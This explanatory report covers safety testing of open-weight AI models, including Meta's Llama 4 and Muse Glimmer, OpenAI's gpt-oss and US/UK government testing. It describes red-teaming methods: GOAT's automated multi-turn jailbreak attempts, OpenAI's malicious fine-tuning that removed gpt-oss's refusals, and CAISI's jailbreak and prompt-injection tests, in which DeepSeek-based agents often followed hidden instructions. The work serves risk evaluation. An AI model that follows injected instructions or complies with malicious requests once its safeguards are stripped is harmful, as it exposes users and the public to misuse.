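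Meta described one new method, Generative Offensive Agent Testing (GOAT), in its announcement of Llama 4. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of public material about the models, describes GOAT as simulating moderately skilled attackers who try to break a model's safeguards over the course of a conversation. Software can hold far more of these conversations than human testers can, which may free people to look for less obvious attacks. But like the red team's prompts, GOAT doesn't test what fine-tuning could do.

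### Testing one version and releasing another

Members of the public tried a version of Llama 4 before its release on LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a public ranking. When Meta announced Llama 4, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for Maverick. That score came from a version Meta labelled "experimental chat", which differed from the version people could download. *The Llama 4 Herd* notes that critics objected and that LMArena changed its policies.

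The episode shows how public testing before release can go wrong. Thousands of people could look for flaws in a model and report them, and the developer could then publish the weights of a different one. Their reports might still help the developer, but they would be weak evidence about the model that everyone else downloads. The episode doesn't show that Llama 4 was less safe than Meta claimed, because LMArena measures which answers people prefer.

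The same thing can happen when chosen reviewers test an intermediate version. Outsiders can't directly check which version of a closed model the reviewers had, but open weights make this easier. Before a review, a developer could give the reviewers a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the weights file. After the release, anyone could calculate the hash of their downloaded file and see whether it matched. A match would show that the developer had committed to that file before the review, but not that the review was any good.

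Small changes to a model can also affect its answers. Meta released Maverick in the number format it had used for its tests and in a compressed one. When its engineers compressed Llama 3.1 405B, the model occasionally gave corrupted answers even though its benchmark scores stayed high. They found a way to prevent this, and Meta says the compressed Maverick keeps its quality, but the model card states that all the reported tests used the uncompressed format.

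### What Meta promised in its Frontier AI Framework

Two months before Llama 4, Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework, which sets out how it decides whether to release its most advanced models. The framework followed voluntary safety commitments that Meta signed in May 2024. It covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta describes catastrophic outcomes and "threat scenarios", the steps through which someone might use a model to bring them about. It then assigns the model to one of three risk levels.

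| Level | What the model does | What Meta promises |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | It can release the model |
| High | Gives significant uplift, but not enough to carry out a scenario | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Makes possible a scenario that would not happen without it, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop development |

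The framework has no separate rules for open weights. Meta promises to test a model with its planned release in mind, whether that is internal use, sharing with a few partners or publishing the weights. Testers are to consider how attackers might improve the model, what tools they could add and how much this would cost. In principle, this answers much of the Center for AI Policy's objection. But the main text lists fine-tuning as one of Meta's own safeguards and not as something attackers might do, so the framework does not clearly commit Meta to testing a model with its safety training removed.

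The framework also leaves a lot to Meta's judgement. The company involves outside experts "when appropriate", and senior managers give the final approval. It sets no numerical limit for significant uplift because it says the science of evaluation isn't good enough yet. It may carry out uplift studies if earlier tests suggest that a model needs closer examination. Meta reported none for Llama 4, possibly because the early tests found that the model lacked the relevant abilities, but it hasn't published results that would let anyone check this.

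If Meta applied these rules to Llama 4, it must have judged the risk to be moderate, since it released the model. The model card doesn't give a risk level.

The framework counts only outcomes that people can't already achieve with existing tools, which is particularly important for open weights. A model reaches the critical level only if a scenario would not happen without that particular model. This applies the idea of marginal risk, and each new open-weight model, including Meta's own, adds to the existing tools that Meta will compare the next one against.

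Meta tells testers to consider the tools that attackers have now, but attackers will be able to use the weights for years, with whatever tools and techniques become available. Wan and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google researchers had already made a model much better at finding security flaws by giving it extra tools and several steps to work through. Meta says it may re-evaluate some models when it revises the framework, but its promise not to release a model would be of no use once that model had been published.

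The framework also contains a version of the many-eyes argument. Meta says that publishing models lets the wider community assess their capabilities independently, which should improve safety and the methods for measuring risk. The framework's topics for future research include better ways to monitor open models after release.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta later built a new family of models called Muse, which it first offered only as closed models. It returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model for people who want to run an AI assistant on their own machines. Meta made it by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and released it under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence common in open-source software.

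Meta's model card *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control as the areas of severe risk. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people can't stop or correct, was not one of the risk areas in the 2025 framework. The card rates the chemical and biological risk no higher than moderate, the level at which the 2025 framework allowed a release.

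Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, a much longer document about a closed model, covers the same three areas. It explains how the company tested the model, how the results compared with its risk thresholds and how it decided to launch. It refers to a newer set of rules, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Tests of a larger model give some idea of what a smaller model trained to imitate it can do, and a model of Glimmer's size will probably be less capable than its teacher. But the Muse Spark report supported the launch of a model that Meta would still control. To judge Glimmer, outsiders need to know what it can do after someone has fine-tuned it for harm, and how far Meta tried to find out.

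That will matter more if Meta publishes a stronger model. Meta said on the day it released Glimmer that Muse Spark 1.2 would also have an open-weight version, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2 on tap*.

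## What OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, OpenAI removed the larger model's refusals, trained it further in biology and hacking, and measured how dangerous it became. It published the results with the weights. Meta's papers, by contrast, leave unclear whether the people in its uplift studies used a model that still had its safety training.

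The numbers in the models' names are their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model scores close to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on tests of reasoning and programming. The larger model fits on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one runs on machines with 16 GB. Both handle only text and are available under the Apache 2.0 licence.

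### Two delays

OpenAI first planned to publish an open-weight model in June 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, postponed it for a reason unrelated to safety, promising "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025).

On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again without giving a new date. He wrote that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) quotes his explanation that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, as adding, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that it can't be retired.

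The delay lasted 25 days. Altman didn't explain which tests OpenAI still had to do, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model during that time or only gathered more evidence about it. The delay does show that OpenAI was willing to miss a date it had announced.

### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests that OpenAI ran in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They begin by criticising other developers for judging the dangers of open weights by how often the model refused unsafe requests, citing Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. This is a little unfair to Meta, which also ran uplift studies, but the criticism of refusal tests is sound, since an attacker can change the published model before using it.

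Their alternative is malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which the developer fine-tunes its own model for harm to estimate the worst that others could do with it. The reasoning is that a company like OpenAI has better training tools than almost any attacker, so if its researchers can't make the model highly dangerous, others will probably fail too, at least with the methods available at the time.

OpenAI tried two things an attacker could do to the model. The simpler one was to remove its refusals. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without making it worse at general science questions. The other was to train the model to be better at the harmful task itself, using specialist material in each field and tools such as a web browser. OpenAI published only a general description of the process and kept the altered models private.

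They did this for biology and hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, also covers AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left that out because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change this. They also fine-tuned only the larger of the two models because it was more capable.

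### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of extra training on a finished one.

Few people who want to cause harm have all of this, so the assumption is cautious. But the assumed limit on the attacker is less firm than it sounds. The main training run of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour, also a seven-figure sum. An attacker with the assumed budget who still couldn't build such a model would mostly lack expertise, data and money for failed attempts.

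METR, one of the outside reviewers, also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't asked reviewers to consider groups with more resources than this attacker, including well-meaning ones. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result for others to develop further. Someone who wanted to use the model for harm wouldn't need a seven-figure budget, because the start-up would have already paid for most of the work.

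### What counts as "High"

OpenAI tested whether a fine-tuned gpt-oss would reach the level it calls "High". In biology, a High model gives novices enough help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. It had judged o3, its strongest reasoning model before that, to be below High in biology and hacking.

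This made o3 a convenient yardstick. If OpenAI's researchers could not get gpt-oss past o3, they could argue that gpt-oss was also below High.

### The results in biology

Wallace and colleagues used four biology tests of their own. The table gives the experts' scores and shows how gpt-oss-120b did after malicious fine-tuning.

| Test | What it asks for | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
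|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers that people usually learn only by working in the field | 80% by consensus, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two | One point above |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54%, with a median of 42% | Below both | Below |
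| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below | Below |

The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused every question, but after fine-tuning it outscored the experts. Reporting only the released model's score would have been very misleading about the model's underlying capabilities.

The model did worst at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had added training material for this task. This matters because a novice trying to grow a dangerous organism will make mistakes, and a model that can't find them is much less useful to them.

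METR explains that ProtocolQA mattered so much because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the experts in OpenAI's earlier tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be close to High but not there, so a model that did well on ProtocolQA might have reached it. The test has only 108 questions, so by the usual formula a score of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points. Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise, but a gap of a few points is still weak evidence that one is better.

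The documents also disagree slightly over Tacit Knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3, while the model card puts o3 ahead. Wallace and colleagues explain that the figures aren't directly comparable because they tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the model card covers the released version. The difference is too small to matter, but it is another case of developers testing one version of a model and publishing another.

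To protect the model, OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halved some of the biology datasets. To test whether the halving had worked, the researchers removed the refusals from o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut, and compared it with gpt-oss. The two were about equally good at biology. Wallace and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, since an attacker might also gain little by putting the biology data back. They didn't test this, and they list such extra training among the things that might make the model more dangerous than they found.

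SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that also tested GPT-5, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model. SecureBio also red-teamed the model by hand and tried it on longer tasks, and found it less reliable than o3, with less thorough answers. At least one outside organisation therefore worked directly with the fine-tuned model, rather than only reviewing OpenAI's methodology.

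### The results in hacking

For hacking, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. It trained the model on the easier puzzles and kept the professional ones for the final test. The extra training helped so little that the gain could be due to chance, and the model scored three points below o3.

OpenAI also ran five simulated attacks on small networks, where the model had to plan and carry out a whole operation. No model, including o3, succeeded at any of them without help. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, giving up on promising approaches and handling tools badly, which had little to do with hacking ability. Since gpt-oss had already had a lot of training in general skills, Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more hacking practice didn't fix these problems.

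A real attacker can keep trying, however. OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, and the researchers estimated how much more repetition would help. They used the formula

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where P(k) is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, p is the chance of success in a single attempt, and α reflects how far the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, each attempt is a fresh chance. If α is less than 1, the model tends to repeat its mistakes and each new attempt adds less. Suppose that p is 5%. Twelve fresh attempts would succeed at least once 46% of the time, but with α at 0.5 this falls to 16%.

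The researchers fitted the formula to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. They thought a well-funded attacker could afford this when privately searching open-source code for weaknesses, though hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. The figure is very rough, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge by calling their method naive. It probably goes far beyond the data, since OpenAI's model card mentions only 16 runs per puzzle.

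OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed all this and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even when fine-tuned with the company's best methods.

Wallace and colleagues noted that they may have underestimated the model because their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they had no real, previously unknown security flaws to train on. Their result is an estimate of what a skilled team could do with gpt-oss at the time of release, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve.

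### Marginal risk as a reason to release

OpenAI then asked whether gpt-oss would make dangerous biological knowledge more available than existing open-weight models did. Wallace and colleagues gave this marginal-risk question more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little about an open model after publishing it.

The core of that reasoning is sensible, even though a release that nobody can undo is usually a reason to worry more about its total effect. If people can already download a model that is just as helpful to a would-be attacker, withholding gpt-oss protects hardly anyone.

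OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Two more Chinese open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, came out during the process, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It concluded that these models were already capable enough that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level of biological ability available in open models.

Changing the comparison models affected the result. SecureBio, an outside group, had compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with R1-0528 and found that gpt-oss generally did somewhat better. In its own follow-up tests, OpenAI found that other open models had caught up. Nobody ran Qwen 3 Thinking or Kimi K2 on SecureBio's four tests, because SecureBio had already finished its analysis.

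The comparison was also uneven in a way that strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but tested the other open models as published, without the same extra training or tools. The other models' worst-case ability was therefore probably higher than their scores, and gpt-oss's lead smaller than it looked. However, both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on TroubleshootingBench. The model card says the release would not significantly advance the field, while the paper says it "may contribute a small amount" of new biological capability.

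Test scores also leave out some things that matter to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, and how often it makes things up. A model that fits on one graphics processor may be more useful to a small group than a much larger one with the same score.

The bigger difficulty with marginal risk is that the standard moves with every release. Suppose developers agree to publish only models that score within three points of the best open model already available. Ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise the best score by up to 30 points. A developer can also pass by waiting for a competitor to release a comparable model first. Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and want developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that small steps do not take open models to the High level unnoticed. They thought it possible that even small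 open models would reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. OpenAI met both conditions with gpt-oss, since it judged the model to be below High and close to what was already available. The decision would be harder if a model reached High when a rival's open model already had, because marginal risk would favour publishing it and absolute risk would not.

### What the outside reviewers saw

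OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI systems exploit software vulnerabilities, to review its methods. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and test tools, and results from an earlier trial of malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini. They also had a one-hour Q&A with the researchers.

The records the reviewers examined were therefore of a different, closed model. They commented before OpenAI ran the full experiment on gpt-oss, so their advice could still improve it, but they were judging only a plan and a trial run. METR later checked how OpenAI had handled its most urgent recommendations by reading the paper, which was published with the weights.

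OpenAI limited reviewers to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and improved either the tests or the methods for bringing out the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry out each recommendation within 14 business days, using data it could get. That would have fitted into the July delay, which contained 17 business days, although METR doesn't connect the two. A new uplift study with human volunteers would have been hard to fit in. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines also invited suggestions for safeguards, but the final version did not. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to publish the weights.

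OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as high urgency. In response, it added training material on laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test, and clarified its assumptions about attackers with few resources. It also created TroubleshootingBench, whose questions the models could not have seen online.

OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent proposals. The first was to let the model generate several answers and pick the best in every test. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little further gain from doing it in the rest. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, on the grounds that it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information. The third was to calculate how much open models could add by answering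 the requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks that most of its tests used. OpenAI also did not act on eight less urgent recommendations, and it published no reasons for those.

### METR's account

METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as high urgency. It later published its own count of what OpenAI had done with them:

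| METR's recommendations | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out more of the model's ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

This adds up to eight, but METR reports that OpenAI counted nine. The difference probably comes from a recommendation for clear criteria for rating a model as High, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR considers only partly addressed. METR counts the other five urgent recommendations as implemented.

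The totals don't quite add up either. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as urgent, SecureBio and Kang made only five between them, but six of theirs would have to be urgent to reach OpenAI's total of 12. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions, but it gives no breakdown by reviewer, so readers can't check this.

The missing criteria are a more serious problem. OpenAI told METR that it decides whether a model is High through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threats and safeguards together. When METR raised the issue again after the release, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had set them. So METR could check whether OpenAI had tested the model well, but not whether the results were below the thresholds. METR suggested that developers publish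 their thresholds, or at least show reviewers any changes before testing starts.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage, which compared the published paper with the earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI considers the contents of such drafts confidential. METR disclosed the removal and said that the approval process had not changed its conclusions.

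METR published its account on 23 October 2025, 79 days after the release. Until then, the public had only OpenAI's summary of what the reviewers had recommended. METR's assessment was fairly positive, so publishing it earlier would probably not have changed the decision to release, but a strongly negative assessment could have been published just as late.

### How much the tests are worth

This was arguably the most thorough published test of its kind at the time. Wallace and colleagues found little earlier work on open-weight releases to draw on. They assumed a well-funded, skilled attacker, reported the model's abilities with its refusals removed, and described the study's weaknesses at length. OpenAI took advice while it could still change the experiment, and added tests as a result. Meta published nothing comparable for Llama 4.

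Meta had run an uplift study for Llama 3.1, measuring whether people planned attacks better with the model, but OpenAI reported none for gpt-oss. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. A developer could both run an uplift study, as Meta did, and remove the model's refusals for testing, as OpenAI did.

OpenAI invited a few parties to comment on its method, decided which comments were in scope and which to adopt, and then judged the results against a standard it did not disclose. No reviewer could stop the release or was free to object publicly before it.

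The two views are compatible. The tests are good evidence that gpt-oss was less capable than o3 in the two fields, and outsiders can repeat part of this work using the weights. The tests are weaker evidence that the release was safe, because that depends on unpublished thresholds and on OpenAI's judgement that it was acceptable to release a model slightly weaker than o3 even though OpenAI could never withdraw it.

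Other checks came only after the release. OpenAI invited the public to red-team gpt-oss, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* as a poster for 2026.

### Have other developers copied it?

Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their work as a guide. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it wanted to use methodology reviews more widely where outsiders can't easily run the tests themselves.

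Limited evidence suggests that few other developers have since followed OpenAI's example. Only one family of models met all the standards in RAND's survey, though a developer could have run malicious fine-tuning and still fallen short of them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little about which attackers they worry about. Developers need to identify these attackers before they can plan a test like OpenAI's, though some may do so privately.

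Cost is one obstacle to repeating this process. OpenAI used its own training system, specialist data and staff who had already built several of the tests, and smaller developers have fewer of these resources. OpenAI's paper also leaves out details they would need to copy the process exactly, though publishing those details would help attackers too.

The method's results would also be more informative if more developers used it. OpenAI did not have the resources to fine-tune every competing model for harm, so it compared a version of its own model fine-tuned to be as harmful as possible with the published versions of the others. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI ran the same kind of test and published the scores, the next developer to rely on marginal risk would know much better what attackers could already do.

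## Government testers and open-weight models

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a public body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Both bodies depend on voluntary agreements and cannot order a developer to hand over a model before release, so a company that does not want to take part can publish its weights without submitting the model for testing.

The American body belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British body, the UK AI Security Institute, dates from 2023 and is part of the government's science and technology department.

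CAISI announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover testing before and after a model's public release, as well as other research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased.

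Developers often give government testers a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none. This suits open-weight models, since a version without safeguards is close to what an attacker could make from downloaded weights. An attacker can also train the model on harmful material, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss, so a version without safeguards isn't quite the worst case.

### No published test of Llama or gpt-oss before release

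The published accounts of Llama 3, Llama 4 and gpt-oss don't mention any testing by either government before release. Meta mentioned outside experts for Llama 3.1 but didn't name them, and its Llama 4 model card doesn't make clear whether any experts came from outside the company. OpenAI named METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang as its gpt-oss reviewers, and none of them is part of either institute.

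The US government probably did not test Llama 3 before its release, because CAISI's predecessor announced its first agreements a month after Meta published Llama 3.1. Meta is also not among the five companies whose agreements CAISI has announced. OpenAI, however, had had an agreement for about a year when it released gpt-oss, so CAISI could have tested that model beforehand.

A test may have happened without anyone publishing it. NIST gave the number of CAISI's evaluations but did not list the models, and some of the work can take place in classified settings.

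In 2024, a week after Llama 3.1 came out, the US Commerce Department concluded that there was no need "right now" to restrict companies from publishing the key components of powerful AI systems (Fortune, 2024).

### The American framework of 2026

The US government became more cautious in April 2026, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding security holes. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and to decide what makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency has a leading role in this work, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI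 Developers* (2026).

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies to allow for up to 30 days of access. The order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or clearance, according to a clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

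This left CAISI's role unclear. Within about a week, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, and to take down its announcement of the May agreements, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. His predecessor had lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

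On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with AI companies at the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. Open models therefore fall outside it, and under a separate clause nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials told American companies that the exclusion also applied to the Chinese open models competing with theirs.

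*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the officials told the companies that adding open-weight models was under consideration. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September, so outsiders know its terms only through leaks. They can't tell, for example, how it treats a model that a company first offers as a hosted service and publishes months later.

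For closed models, the framework improves on some of the reviews that companies had arranged themselves. Its thirty days contain about 21 working days, roughly what the European code of practice treats as adequate, whereas the UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they planned to release, which reduces the risk that the public gets a different model from the one the government tested. Developers of open-weight models would benefit from both features, but they get neither because of the exclusion.

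### Why leave open weights out?

The White House hasn't explained the exclusion. According to Tech Brew, one likely reason is that anyone can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, which would make a government review of little use.

This objection has some force because a company can still tighten the filters on a closed model after a review, and the government can check later whether this worked. Once a model's weights are published, the developer has no such control for a reviewer to certify.

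But a review can also measure what a model can do regardless of its safeguards. CAISI already tests closed models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing an open-weight model the same way would show the developer roughly what capabilities it was about to make available to everyone.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, instead answers the objection by noting that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, either by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. This reply is weaker because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data and refuse the job, whereas nobody can refuse a person who already has the weights.

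Tech Brew thought that competition with China was probably the bigger reason. A voluntary American review can't make Moonshot AI or DeepSeek submit anything. In practice it would apply to American developers such as Meta and Nvidia, and might delay each of their releases by a month without delaying those of their Chinese rivals. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open models had a "tremendous role" to play and that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours.

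Another argument concerns marginal risk. The framework is meant for the most capable models, and open-weight models have usually been some way behind them. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued in July that publishing Kimi K3's weights carried few risks because the model was still below the level at which hacking ability becomes dangerous. It also mentioned a rumoured plan to speed American models to market if they were no more capable than the best Chinese open models. That plan would make marginal risk an official standard, even though the standard changes with every release.

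### Why include them?

The main argument for including open-weight models is that a review before release is most useful when the developer can't reverse the release. MacCarthy adds that the reasons for supervising closed models also apply to open ones. He argues that it would be strange if Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 excused that model from the tests that the closed version 1.1 went through.

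MacCarthy also cites a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. This confirms that someone had removed the model's refusals, but it doesn't show whether the instructions would have worked. That is harder to determine, and a government has the laboratories and experts to do it.

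The lag behind closed models is also only limited reassurance. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models trailed the best closed models on hacking tasks by four to seven months. If that gap held, open models would match Mythos's April capabilities between August and November. Transformer itself expected Chinese developers to reach a dangerous level within about six months, and to stop publishing their best weights when they did. An exclusion that made sense in July could therefore become a serious problem within the year, and the government would need to notice in time.

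Chinese developers pose a harder problem. MacCarthy wants the United States to make safety testing a condition of selling any model there, and to ban those that fail. He answers the objection that copies would spread anyway by arguing that most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would probably keep a model out of ordinary businesses. It would do much less against a determined attacker, who needs only one copy and, for a model as small as gpt-oss-20b, a good ordinary computer.

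Companies on both sides of the argument have money at stake. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells closed models, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes curbs on open models, and his company sells the chips that run them. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, has accused OpenAI and Anthropic of trying to eliminate their open-source competition.

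### Testing models that are already public

A government doesn't need an agreement with the developer to test a model it can download. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It ran them on its own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. One of the American models was gpt-oss, which had been public for eight weeks.

When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, would follow hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to do so than the American ones.

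These results help a company choose a model for customer service, where customers may try jailbreaks and strangers may send hostile documents. They are less useful for judging what a criminal could do, since fine-tuning removes the refusals of American open-weight models too.

CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and promised to publish the weights later, so testers could begin with the public hosted version. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the launch, although CAISI had been under orders since June to stop publishing.

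The assessment included ExploitBench, which gives a model a security flaw and measures how often the model can turn it into a complete working attack. This is closer to real hacking than a security quiz, though the model doesn't have to find the flaw first. Moonshot itself said K3 was weaker overall than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The evaluations didn't lead to restrictions. According to Straight Arrow News, officials had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist, warning American firms against their models, and making firms that host the models liable for security breaches. They dropped these ideas because they feared they would stifle innovation. K3 revived the debate, partly because officials accused Moonshot of copying American models. But 12 days after the joint assessment, the White House told companies that open-weight models were outside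 its framework.

A joint report by two House committees, published on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the ways the models behave differently. Some of its recommendations are grouped under the heading "Know What Is Running".

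### Changes since October 2026

By early December the administration had announced no change to the exclusion, but it had brought its testers closer to the White House. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

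The centre still had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Critics told the news agency that political control might lead officials to soften or suppress findings, while others hoped it would bring the centre more influence and money. The lack of published research matters particularly for open-weight models because the government can't fix a model for everyone once it is public, and publishing its findings is one of the few ways it can still help users.

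Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI, after testing it on about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

The companies that signed Trump's voluntary AI safety accord in September, including Meta and Nvidia, have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They will also announce how they plan to stop their models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor could examine an open-weight model before release, but the companies' internal controls would not cover downloaded copies.

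Developers of open models are also building their own tests. On 1 December, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, free software it made with Microsoft and others to find and reduce security risks in models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). A small developer could run it before publishing weights, though nothing requires this.

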